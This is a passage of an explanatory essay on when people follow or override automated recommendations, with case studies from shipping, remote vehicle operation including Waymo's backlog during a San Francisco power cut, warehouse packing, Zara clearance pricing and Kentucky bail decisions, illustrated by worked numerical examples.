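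The officers did not press the captain very hard. The third mate told a sailor that he trusted the captain's experience, but said that being so close to such winds "doesn't even sound right". The NTSB thought the captain might have understood the danger better if his officers had been more assertive, but it also faulted him for giving their suggestions too little weight.

Nobody ashore recommended a safer route. The company did not track the ship's position relative to the storm or help the captain avoid it, and the NTSB found that its poor oversight contributed to the sinking. A shore centre watching the same bulletins could have warned the captain hours before his last chance to escape the storm, although he might have ignored that warning too.

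### Was the captain under pressure?

The NTSB found no direct evidence that the company pressured the captain to keep to his schedule. But it concluded that the schedule could have influenced him, because delays are expensive and captains have to justify changing route.

His behaviour a month earlier is evidence against this explanation. He told his managers that he would avoid Tropical Storm Erika by taking the Old Bahama Channel, which added 160 miles, and a vice-president agreed with his assessment. But during the final voyage, he asked permission to take the same channel home, describing the request as a courtesy. He was also waiting to hear whether he would be posted to one of the company's new ships, and a recorded conversation suggests that he feared losing his job. Customers expected the southbound cargo on time, whereas the return schedule had time to spare.

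The Nautical Institute distinguishes explicit pressure, such as an order to arrive by a certain time, from implicit pressure, in which people infer what their company wants. It also describes self-induced pressure, which comes from a person's own idea of when to finish a job. Explicit pressure may leave a written record, but investigators can seldom see implicit pressure. The lack of direct evidence therefore makes an order to hurry unlikely, but it reveals much less about what the captain thought his employer wanted.

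Pressure alone would probably not have kept the captain from detouring. In the worked example, even a large personal penalty raised the threshold for a detour only to 13.8%, and a captain who believed he would pass 22 miles from the centre of a major hurricane would estimate the danger as far higher. He more likely did not believe that he would pass so close. The NTSB suggests that he expected the storm to turn north and paid less attention to forecasts that contradicted him, and that surviving severe storms had made him overconfident. A wish to arrive on time may have made the favourable forecast easier to believe.

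### How captains use route advice in ice

Lehtola, Montewka and Salokannel (2019), in *Sea Captains’ Views on Automated Ship Route Optimization in Ice-covered Waters*, asked eight seafarers to plan four winter voyages in the Baltic. Six were captains or senior officers with experience of ice, and the other two were deck ratings without it who worked together on a single plan. Everyone had ordinary charts and ice maps. For half of the voyages, each participant also had two maps from a route-planning program the researchers had developed. One showed how fast the ship could travel through each area, and the other marked the fastest area and showed how long a detour would take. The program used a conventional path-finding algorithm, not a trained AI model.

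As the researchers had predicted, the inexperienced ratings followed the program's suggestions. The others were more selective. On one voyage, the program favoured a channel of easier ice near the Finnish coast. One captain with the extra maps moved towards it, but others stayed further out because a southerly wind could push the ice against the coast and trap the ship, which might then run aground. Another participant took a route through the islands, perhaps because he had worked there as an ice pilot.

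On a different voyage, the extra maps seem to have prevented an unnecessary detour. Participants without them swung towards Sweden to avoid ice, while most of those who had them kept to a straighter path because the maps showed that the ship could easily get through. One very experienced captain with the maps still stayed near the Swedish coast, and said he wanted to see the ice chart on the ship's navigation display. Lehtola and colleagues think he distrusted a conclusion whose data he could not inspect. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful when they let people verify the answer.

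Participants also asked where icebreakers were working, which channels other ships had recently used, and whether wind was compressing the ice. The program lacked this information, so several of their overrides were reasonable. However, nobody sailed the routes, so the workshop cannot show which overrides were right. The participants also had no schedule to keep, and eight people are too few to estimate how often captains would follow such advice.

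The same seafarers described real advice from icebreaker crews, who send ships a series of points to follow through the ice. A captain may leave this route, but a ship that gets stuck far from it will wait longer for help. According to one captain, some ships' crews follow the points "to the dot" because they fear not getting help at all. Others leave the route when they can see easier ice nearby, often after asking permission.

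Slower rescue is a real consequence of misjudging the ice, unlike a form or a reprimand. It makes sense for icebreaker crews to keep ships together because they can then help more of them. A captain who follows the crews' route exactly may therefore be making a good decision, even if she can see a slightly faster route.

Schedules make these choices harder. One participant said companies plan the same timetable for summer and winter, so crews speed up or take shortcuts when ice delays them. Better arrival estimates could help more than better routes if companies used them to set realistic schedules.

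### What a pilot ashore cannot perceive

In remote pilotage, a pilot advises a ship from a centre on shore instead of boarding it. She can combine radar, charts and the positions that ships broadcast, and may have a wider view of the traffic than the captain. But she cannot feel the ship lean or vibrate, see how the water is moving around the bow, or notice that the person at the wheel has misunderstood an instruction. A delay or a fault on the radio link can also make good advice arrive too late.

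Better sensors could give an adviser ashore some of this information, but sensors fail. El Faro sailed with a faulty wind gauge, and the captain said on the bridge that he doubted its readings. An adviser who received only the numbers might have believed them. In ice, a captain may see an easier path that is not on the pilot's map, much as Lehtola and colleagues' participants described.

The captain remains responsible for the ship even when someone ashore knows more about the traffic. International safety rules give the captain overriding authority on safety and pollution, so she can refuse a charterer's shortcut or an adviser's route. The Nautical Institute warns owners against using this authority as an excuse to put commercial pressure on captains. It wants owners to deal with unreasonable deadlines before passing orders to the ship, because a captain who can refuse may still worry that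 refusing will hurt her career.

### How an automated vehicle gets help

A remote worker can help an automated vehicle by driving it or by answering its queries while it drives itself. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs "fleet response" agents to answer such queries, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. When a Waymo vehicle requests confirmation of its plan, the plan is a recommendation to the agent, who acts as the operator.

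Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop and request remote help when they are unsure. This resembles Patriot's firing by consent, since in both cases nothing happens until a person acts. Stopping is usually a safe default on a quiet street, but at a busy junction it delays the traffic behind the vehicle, which may include an ambulance.

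Remote drivers have a harder job than agents who answer questions, because they have to understand an unfamiliar scene and steer through it without feeling the vehicle move or hearing what is around it. In *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023) tested whether on-screen advice would make this easier. Their 22 participants, mostly computer science students, drove simulated cars with a keyboard. Each completed six tasks with advice and six without, half of them on a motorway and half in a city with traffic lights.

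The adviser was largely rule-based. It measured the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles every 30 milliseconds and estimated how long the driver would need to overtake, based partly on a test of her reaction time. It showed a green arrow if the next lane was faster and would stay clear for long enough. A red triangle meant she should slow down because she was less than two seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead, and a stop sign meant she should stop for a light.

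With advice, participants ran an average of 0.18 red lights each, compared with 0.82 without it, or about four in total instead of 18. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire was also lower with advice, at 40.8 compared with 47.6. Both differences were statistically significant.

Advice did not reduce collisions during overtaking. Participants had 15 collisions in 66 motorway tasks with the adviser and 15 in 66 without it. That is almost one collision for every four tasks, though Trabelsi and colleagues describe the number as low. Independent raters judged the overtaking more efficient with advice but not significantly safer. Participants also braked for longer at traffic lights with advice, which the researchers say could mean more caution or worse planning.

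Trabelsi and colleagues did not report how often participants followed the advice or how they responded when it was wrong. The experiment also did not include several vehicles waiting for the same driver. It therefore shows that advice can help a remote driver at traffic lights, but provides little evidence about over-reliance or working under the pressure of a queue.

### When a remote monitor should step in

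Someone who watches several automated vehicles has to decide which ones need help. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people monitored videos of three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. When a vehicle seemed stuck, participants could assign it to another remote worker. The screen showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, with a short message giving the reason, such as traffic lights or congestion.

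A coloured border showed the vehicle's own assessment. Green meant the vehicle was moving, and red meant it might be unable to continue. The border turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, which meant the stop was probably temporary. Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for one vehicle's last stop in each session, expecting participants to miss more vehicles that needed help.

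The opposite happened. Without the alert, participants intervened significantly more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The alert had reduced unnecessary interventions, as the paper's title says, but it had also discouraged useful ones. This makes sense because Bogg and Birrell had told participants that amber meant the vehicle would probably move again, even though they had intended it to draw attention to vehicles that might be stuck.

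The missing alert may also have worried people. By the last stop, they had seen the border turn amber many times, so an unchanged border could have looked like a fault. The experiment cannot fully separate the calming effect of an alert from the alarming effect of its absence.

Participants were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, whether or not it needed help. More than half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took an average of 45 seconds. Participants said they could not tell how the boarding was going, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or more messages.

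Participants relied most on explicit requests. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Some vehicles that needed attention stopped without giving a reason, so these high rates do not show good judgement. Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle send a reassuring message when it is working normally and no message when it is unsure. That might prevent needless interventions, but a person would have to notice one vehicle's silence while watching eight others. An explicit request for help seems safer whenever the vehicle can send one.

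Whether the amber alert is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does. An unnecessary intervention wastes a remote worker's time, and a missed one leaves a vehicle blocking the road. In the experiment, intervening did not make any other vehicle wait, but in a real control centre each needless intervention could delay an urgent one.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote agents to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose sharply, a backlog formed, and late answers added to the congestion.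 Waymo eventually suspended its service.

City officials later described a more serious disruption. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a March 2026 hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

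Waymo's figure of 7,000 and the city's 1,500 can't be combined into a failure rate, because one vehicle could cross many signals before it stalled. But by both accounts, remote agents could not answer quickly enough. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

A small increase in demand can cause a long queue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 agents each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If vehicles send 30 requests a minute, agents can keep up and most waits are short. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the next request will wait 15 minutes. The real queue might grow more slowly, because a waiting vehicle sends no new requests, or more quickly, because stalled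 vehicles block others that then need help.

A company can plan for ordinary requests by assuming that only a few vehicles will have trouble at once. That assumption fails when a power cut puts out hundreds of traffic signals. Koopman called the jam an "operational management failure" and did not think the vehicles' software had failed.

More agents would not have solved every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and vehicles that lose contact with their remote agents cannot get answers. An analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents may need to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent sees only one vehicle's request.

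Waymo responded by giving its vehicles more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions without asking agents as often. It also told the hearing that it had trained more of its hotline staff and introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems. Asking less often makes sense if agents nearly always approve the vehicle's plan. For example, if one plan in 1,000 is wrong and would cause a loss of 10,000, a perfect check prevents an average loss of 10 per plan. If each second of delay causes a loss of 1, the check is useful only when the agent answers in less than ten seconds, and a 15-minute wait would cause a loss of 900.

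But a power cut may also make the vehicle's plans less reliable. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and human drivers do not always treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If one plan in 50 were wrong, the same check would be worth a delay of 200 seconds. Waymo's account does not include how often agents rejected a vehicle's plan or gave wrong answers themselves, so it is unclear how much safety the checks provided.

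At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its vehicles. Waymo declined to disclose how long stalled vehicles had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it operated for each remote agent, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without the number of vehicles per agent, the city cannot estimate how large a surge would cause another backlog.

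## Warehouse packers and shop managers

Whether overrides help is easier to study in warehouses and shops than at sea or in a remote control centre. Packers and shop managers make thousands of small decisions that company computers already record, and most mistakes do so little harm that researchers can experiment on real work.

Studies of packers at Alibaba, pricing managers at Zara and merchants at a car-parts retailer counted overrides and examined their effect on packing time, revenue or profit. The recommendations came from forecasting and optimisation software rather than chatbots or AI agents, although Alibaba also used machine learning to predict what its packers would do.

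### Why packers switch boxes

Packers in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for an order, which items to put in it and in what sequence. The algorithm is designed to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

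The algorithm does not account for the way some items fold or squash, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain, so a packer who knows which ones do can sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than the one recommended. At other times, a packer cannot or will not follow complicated instructions exactly, and takes a larger box.

The firm pays for the extra cardboard. The benefit to the packer is less obvious, because Sun and colleagues found that overrides increased packing time. But switching to a larger box can still be quicker than persisting with the small one. An order that makes a packer give up was probably going to be slow anyway, and she has already spent time on the first box. In the invented figures below, labour costs 0.2 cents a second and a larger box costs 5 cents extra.

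| How the packer handles a difficult order | Time | Labour | Extra cardboard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists with the small box | 90 seconds | 18 cents | None | 18 cents |
| Starts with the small box, then switches | 75 seconds | 15 cents | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| Uses the larger box from the start | 60 seconds | 12 cents | 5 cents | 17 cents |

Switching to a larger box saves the packer 15 seconds. It saves the firm 3 cents in labour but costs it 5 cents in cardboard. Both would be better off if the algorithm had recommended the larger box.

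Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts which orders packers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the recommendation for those orders in advance. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, it targeted orders with more than a 50% predicted chance of an override. Sun and colleagues tested it in a large field experiment, randomly assigning orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old algorithm and 23.8% with the new one. The average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

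That is only about six fewer switches per 100 packages. If they accounted for the whole time saving, each avoided switch would have to save almost 80% of the average packing time per order. More likely, the new recommendations also sped up orders that packers would otherwise have squeezed into the small box as instructed. The old algorithm was probably slowing down people who followed it, and counting overrides would not have revealed this.

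The predictions were useful but imprecise. Packers switched boxes on targeted packages about five times as often as they overrode instructions in general, but under the old algorithm they did not switch to a larger box for seven in ten targeted packages. A larger box wastes cardboard when the small one would have been easy to pack. If an easy order takes 60 seconds to pack in either box, then based on the figures in the table, recommending the larger box is worthwhile only when the chance of a switch is above 62.5%.

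Alibaba might spend more on boxes but would save more through fewer delays, according to Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020). The school, where Zhang taught, put the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

### Quotas as a delay cost

A work quota makes delays matter to packers in a way that may have little to do with what their time is worth to the firm. Suppose a packer has to finish 400 packages in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. She falls 18 seconds behind if she persists with the difficult order in the table, but only three seconds behind if she switches boxes.

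How much a packer loses by taking longer over one order varies during the shift. She loses nothing if she is far ahead of her quota or too far behind to reach it, and the quota matters most when she is close to missing it.

A quota also encourages packers to switch to a larger box than recommended, because this saves time even though it wastes cardboard. It discourages them from saving cardboard by folding a coat to fit a smaller box, which probably takes longer. Charging packers for larger boxes would remove the incentive to waste cardboard, but would also penalise them when the instructions were too hard to follow.

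There is little public field evidence on how quotas change people's use of recommendations. Pay tied to the result the firm wants should avoid the conflict, but at Zara it did not make managers follow the software.

### Stock and revenue at Zara

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale that lasts 10 to 12 weeks. One manager for each country decides the markdowns, with the help of a small committee. At the start of a sale, the manager may have to set hundreds of prices a week.

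As a rule of thumb, managers used to work out how long the stock would last at the current rate of sale, and cut the price if it would outlast the clearance period. They also merged price categories to have fewer prices to set later. Under Zara's rules, they cannot split merged categories again.

Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, describe the software they designed with Zara's pricing team to replace this process. It forecasts demand and calculates which prices should bring in the most revenue. They tested it in a controlled field experiment in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, and clearance revenue rose by about 6%.

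Zara expected managers to follow the software willingly because their pay rose with revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the winter sale of 2010. Managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Most overrides were deeper price cuts. Franchise managers set a lower price than the software recommended in 38.5% of cases and a higher one in 15.1%. Across all countries, the median recommendation was no price change, while the managers' median decision was a 20% cut.

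Managers may have cut prices because they could see unsold stock but not the revenue a higher price would have brought in. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left. At €50 it sells 60 of them and takes €3,000, and at €30 it sells 95 and takes €2,850. The lower price brings in €150 less but leaves five coats on the rack instead of 40.

The records fit this explanation. Managers of both kinds were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to the prominence of stock figures and to managers' attachment to the old rule, but acknowledge that they cannot prove what managers were thinking.

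It is also hard to show that particular overrides were wrong. According to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), managers who overrode the software more often earned less revenue, but they may have had more difficult markets. The 2008 trial is better evidence, although it tested the whole pricing process in two countries rather than individual overrides. If its result holds elsewhere, many of the later price cuts were cases of under-reliance on the software. No obvious override penalty explains this, since the managers' pay was linked to revenue and they shared the firm's goal. They probably misjudged which price would achieve it.

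More work had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. With each additional price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the recommendations, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, though the evidence for the franchises is weaker. The experiments on time pressure also had mixed results, but at Zara the difference appeared among people who used the same software for the same task.

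Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the difference came from working among colleagues. The managers of Zara's own stores worked together at headquarters in Spain and may have wanted to prove themselves when the work got harder. Franchise managers worked separately and could leave the problem to the software without anyone noticing. If so, following a recommendation can count against an operator personally, as can overriding one. Overrides that merged categories also reduced the number of prices to set in later weeks, which would appeal most to managers who had too many to set.

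### A figure to compare with

Zara then tried to draw managers' attention to revenue. In the summer sale of 2011, it added a figure to their screens showing clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's value at regular prices. Adherence did not change significantly. In the summer of 2012, it added the manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier, and franchise managers began to follow the software more often.

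Every manager received both changes at the same time, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had no unaffected group to compare them with. They used *difference-in-differences*, taking the change in adherence among managers of Zara's own stores as an estimate of what would have happened at the franchises without the new screen. After adjustment for experience with the software and number of stores, adherence fell by about 1.5 percentage points at Zara's own stores following the second change and rose by about 8 at the franchises. The estimated effect is the difference, roughly 9.5 points.

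This comparison is valid only if adherence in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The comparison managers also saw the new screen and had asked for some of the changes, so the method may underestimate the effect. But franchise managers started from a lower level and might have caught up anyway. The researchers call these results preliminary. They argue that a reminder to use the software would have worked the first time, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

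The franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15.3 percentage points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7 points. Part of this may be chance, because people with an unusually low or high rate in one season tend to be closer to average in the next, but that would not explain the overall rise.

Even after both changes, average adherence stayed below 70%. Zara's revenue measure improved between 2010 and 2013, but many other things could have changed in three years.

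### What people know that the software does not

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts to test how merchants' power to override the software's recommendations affected profitability. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that merchants overrode the recommendations 71.24% of the time, and that this reduced profitability by 5.77%. However, the effect depended on the product's age, with overrides increasing profitability for products whose sales were growing and reducing it for those in decline.

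This is probably because the software forecasts demand from past sales, and a new product has few. A merchant might know, before sales rise, that a popular car is reaching the age when a certain part wears out. Her judgment adds less for an old part with years of sales records. A retailer that banned all overrides would avoid the average loss but give up the gains on newer products. It could instead allow overrides only for products with little sales history.

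*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes similar findings from another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the software when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. But their overrides could make forecasts worse when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives, even if they had useful private information.

Some overrides concern timing rather than the decision itself. In a field experiment on automatic reordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed orders it did not. Delaying an order can be sensible if a manager expects information soon, but these managers delayed orders constantly.

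Researchers can measure the effect of overrides directly by blocking some at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did so in a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, and found that blocking human price changes improved results on average. To limit the risk to the business, they used a predictive measure to restrict the experiment to changes likely to do relatively badly. The results suggest that software can identify some bad overrides in advance, but they don't show whether people's price changes were worse in general.

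Amazon seems to be planning a blunter approach, enforcing the recommendations of software that assigns warehouse staff. According to the Shopifreaks newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, managers had been bypassing the software. Some complained that it recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages, or moved people away from urgent work. One asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavily built man was better at a certain physical job than a slight 67-year-old woman. An Amazon planning document reportedly described enforcement as "our highest-leverage mechanism".

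These are complaints rather than measurements, and a manager's idea of who suits a job may be a stereotype rather than private information. But enforcement would discourage all overrides, including those based on real knowledge. If Amazon first recorded managers' reasons and the results, it could learn which overrides to keep.

### Advice that people follow only in part

Sun and colleagues changed their recommendations because they expected packers to override some of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask more generally what software should recommend to people who will follow only part of its advice.

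For a single decision, software should usually recommend the best action, as long as people are equally likely to follow any recommendation. They do better each time they follow it, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. But in a sequence of decisions, the first step of the best plan may be a mistake for someone who does not take the second.

Suppose a shop manager can either cut a price now or hold it. She usually cuts it, which brings in 100. If she holds the price and then follows a recommendation to make a small cut next week, she brings in 110. But if she holds it and then returns to her old habits and slashes the price, she brings in only 60. Let *a* be the probability that she follows each recommendation. Once she has held the price:

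**expected revenue = 110a + 60(1 − a)**

This is more than 100 only if *a* is above 80%. The last column below also includes the times when she ignores the first recommendation and cuts the price immediately.

| Chance that she follows each recommendation | Revenue if the software recommends a cut now | Revenue if the software recommends holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 92 |
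| 61% | 100 | 94.2 |
| 80% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 104.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 110 |

The best decision is to hold the price, but the best advice to a manager who follows 61% of recommendations is to cut it. If a better screen raised her adherence to 70%, revenue would rise to 96.5, still less than she would earn without the software.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any level of adherence between 0% and 100%, and any size of loss, there is a problem in which advice that would be ideal for someone who always followed it does worse than existing practice by that amount. The proof establishes that such losses are possible, but not that they are typical. They also construct a case in which the software's plan and the person's habits are both flawed, but a mixture of the two does better than either.

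To apply this, a designer has to know how often people follow the advice and what they do when they don't. The advice can also be too timid. If software recommended only what managers already did, they would follow it, but it would have no value. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, criticise the more common mistake of focusing on predicting outcomes without modelling how a recommendation will change people's decisions.

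An online game provides some evidence that advice can be worth giving even when most people don't follow it. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, by Lee and Sinchaisri, revisits an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen. After the fastest cook left, some participants got a tip from an algorithm to have the slow server cook two of the four burgers, while others got a tip from earlier players to have the server cook only one. People followed the players' tip 83–88% of the time and the algorithm's 24–48% of the time. Yet 19% of those who received the algorithm's tip got the best possible result in the final round, compared with less than 1% of everyone else.

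The tip worked only as part of a wider plan. One participant tried it in the first round after the cook left and needed 41 units of time, then abandoned it and needed 38. The best possible result was 34. Another participant disliked the tip because it seemed to slow them down and they earned no bonus in those rounds. Like a quota, a bonus for each round penalizes the slow attempts people need to learn a better method.

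### From cheap mistakes to dangerous ones

These override rates are very weak evidence of what a pilot or a missile crew would do. A packer who chooses the wrong box wastes a few cents and has another order to pack a minute later, so she can learn from her mistakes. Researchers can average over thousands of those mistakes or randomly change the advice, but they couldn't randomly block pilots from overriding collision warnings.

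Averages can also mislead when a rare mistake is disastrous. Suppose an override gains 1 on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and loses 10,000 on the other. It loses 9 on average, but a study of 300 such overrides has a 74% chance of including no disaster, in which case every override would look beneficial. A few hundred decisions might be enough to evaluate overrides at a car-parts retailer, but the same number could support the wrong policy for a safety system.

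The finding about private information should apply more widely, because it depends on what information the person and the machine each have rather than on the stakes. A recommendation based on little relevant data deserves more scrutiny whether it concerns a new car part or an unfamiliar radar track. But a Patriot crew had about a minute to use what it knew, compared with the days a merchant usually has.

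The argument about partial adherence does not depend on the stakes either, but its remedy can be much harder to apply in some settings than in others. Alibaba's remedy was to use some extra cardboard. TCAS calculates its advisories on the assumption that pilots start to respond within five seconds, and radar recordings suggest that many do not. Engineers could allow for slower responses by issuing advisories earlier, when it is less certain that the aircraft are on course to collide, but pilots would then receive more needless advisories and might come to ignore the necessary ones too.

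## Judges and bail recommendations

A judge may face public anger if a defendant she releases before trial commits a violent crime, whereas hardly anyone notices when a packer chooses the wrong box. If the judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody will ever know. Bail decisions therefore show unusually clearly how blame affects whether people follow or override a recommendation.

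Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant from jail before trial. Often the condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to go home. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the 83 days before his trial in jail.

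### From a score to a recommendation

Kentucky's risk score in 2011 was a points checklist based on a regression of past cases, so it is not evidence about modern AI. A pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed the defendant and answered 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 to 24 high risk.

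Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer described the case to a judge by telephone. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, and decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. She had no emergency to deal with, unlike a missile crew, so the pressure presumably came from the number of cases. Asking a few more questions would have delayed the defendant only slightly, while a wrong decision could keep him in jail for weeks.

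A score ranks defendants by risk, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. Kentucky's legislature did so in June 2011 with House Bill 463, which recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, a step that had been optional. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

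About 90% of defendants scored below the legislature's cut-off of 14 points, although judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, applied to the same predictions, would have matched what judges were already doing. To follow the recommendations under the 14-point cut-off, judges had to release many more defendants without money bail.

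### How judges responded

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first study of the reform. In the months after the reform took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020).

In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Releasing more defendants without money bail may not reduce detention much, because some of them would have paid bail and been released anyway. For example, if judges stop requiring money bail from 13 of every 100 defendants, and nine of those 13 would have paid it, only four more are released.

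The later decline may mean that judges went back to their old habits. But Kentucky replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were responding to different scores. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges varied widely in how closely they followed recommendations, which a statewide average does not show.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most places introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one affects decisions. In Kentucky, judges already had access to the score when recommendations were introduced. Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same.

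After the reform, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges still required money bail or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended release without money bail. They treated high-risk defendants much as before.

Some of this increase may have come from judges who had ignored the score until the law made them consider it. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each cut-off. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges granted release without money bail to those just below.

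| Cut-off | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The reform created a difference in recommendations only at the upper cut-off, where defendants with 13 points received a recommendation and those with 14 did not. The gap there before the reform reflects the difference in labels and the higher share of defendants with felony convictions just above the cut-off. Subtracting this gap from the one after the reform leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation, if judges had always used the labels.

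The lower cut-off provides a check on this, because both sides had the same recommendation. Before the reform, the gap there was 80% as large as it was afterwards, which suggests that judges had used the labels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for the other 20% lowers the estimate at the upper cut-off by at most 1.6 percentage points. The recommendation itself therefore raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted such release to only 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, so this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

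These figures are less certain than they look, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the reform. But a simpler comparison supports them. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points, so judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk". Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, from 66%.

### A recommendation as protection from blame

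If the recommendation did not give judges new information about risk, it must have affected them in some other way. Albright proposes that it made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

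In the formula for the override threshold, this protection reduces L, the loss from following a wrong recommendation, as the judge experiences it. Suppose, with invented figures, that jailing someone who would have behaved well loses 20, and releasing someone who absconds or commits a crime loses 80. Let B be the personal loss to the judge, in blame, when a release goes wrong. She does best for herself by releasing a defendant when:

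**risk of misconduct < 20 / (100 + B)**

| What the judge faces | Blame if a release goes wrong (B) | Releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| No blame | 0 | 20% |
| Blame, with no recommendation | 100 | 10% |
| Blame, with a recommendation to release | 20 | 17% |
| Blame, with a recommendation to detain | 200 | 7% |

A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 15% releases him if she fears no blame. If she expects the blame shown in the second row, she jails him. If she then receives a recommendation to release, she releases him, although her estimate of his risk is still 15%. In this example, the recommendation corrects a distortion caused by the fear of blame.

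Albright's results do not prove that blame explains the judges' behavior. Judges may have felt that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or they may have found it easier to follow a recommendation than to give a reason for overriding it. The second explanation seems weak, since the reason took only a few words. In a shorter abstract of the paper, Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which allows for motives other than blame.

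Elections provide a more direct test, because they expose judges to more public scrutiny without changing defendants' risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the extra detentions made the public safer.

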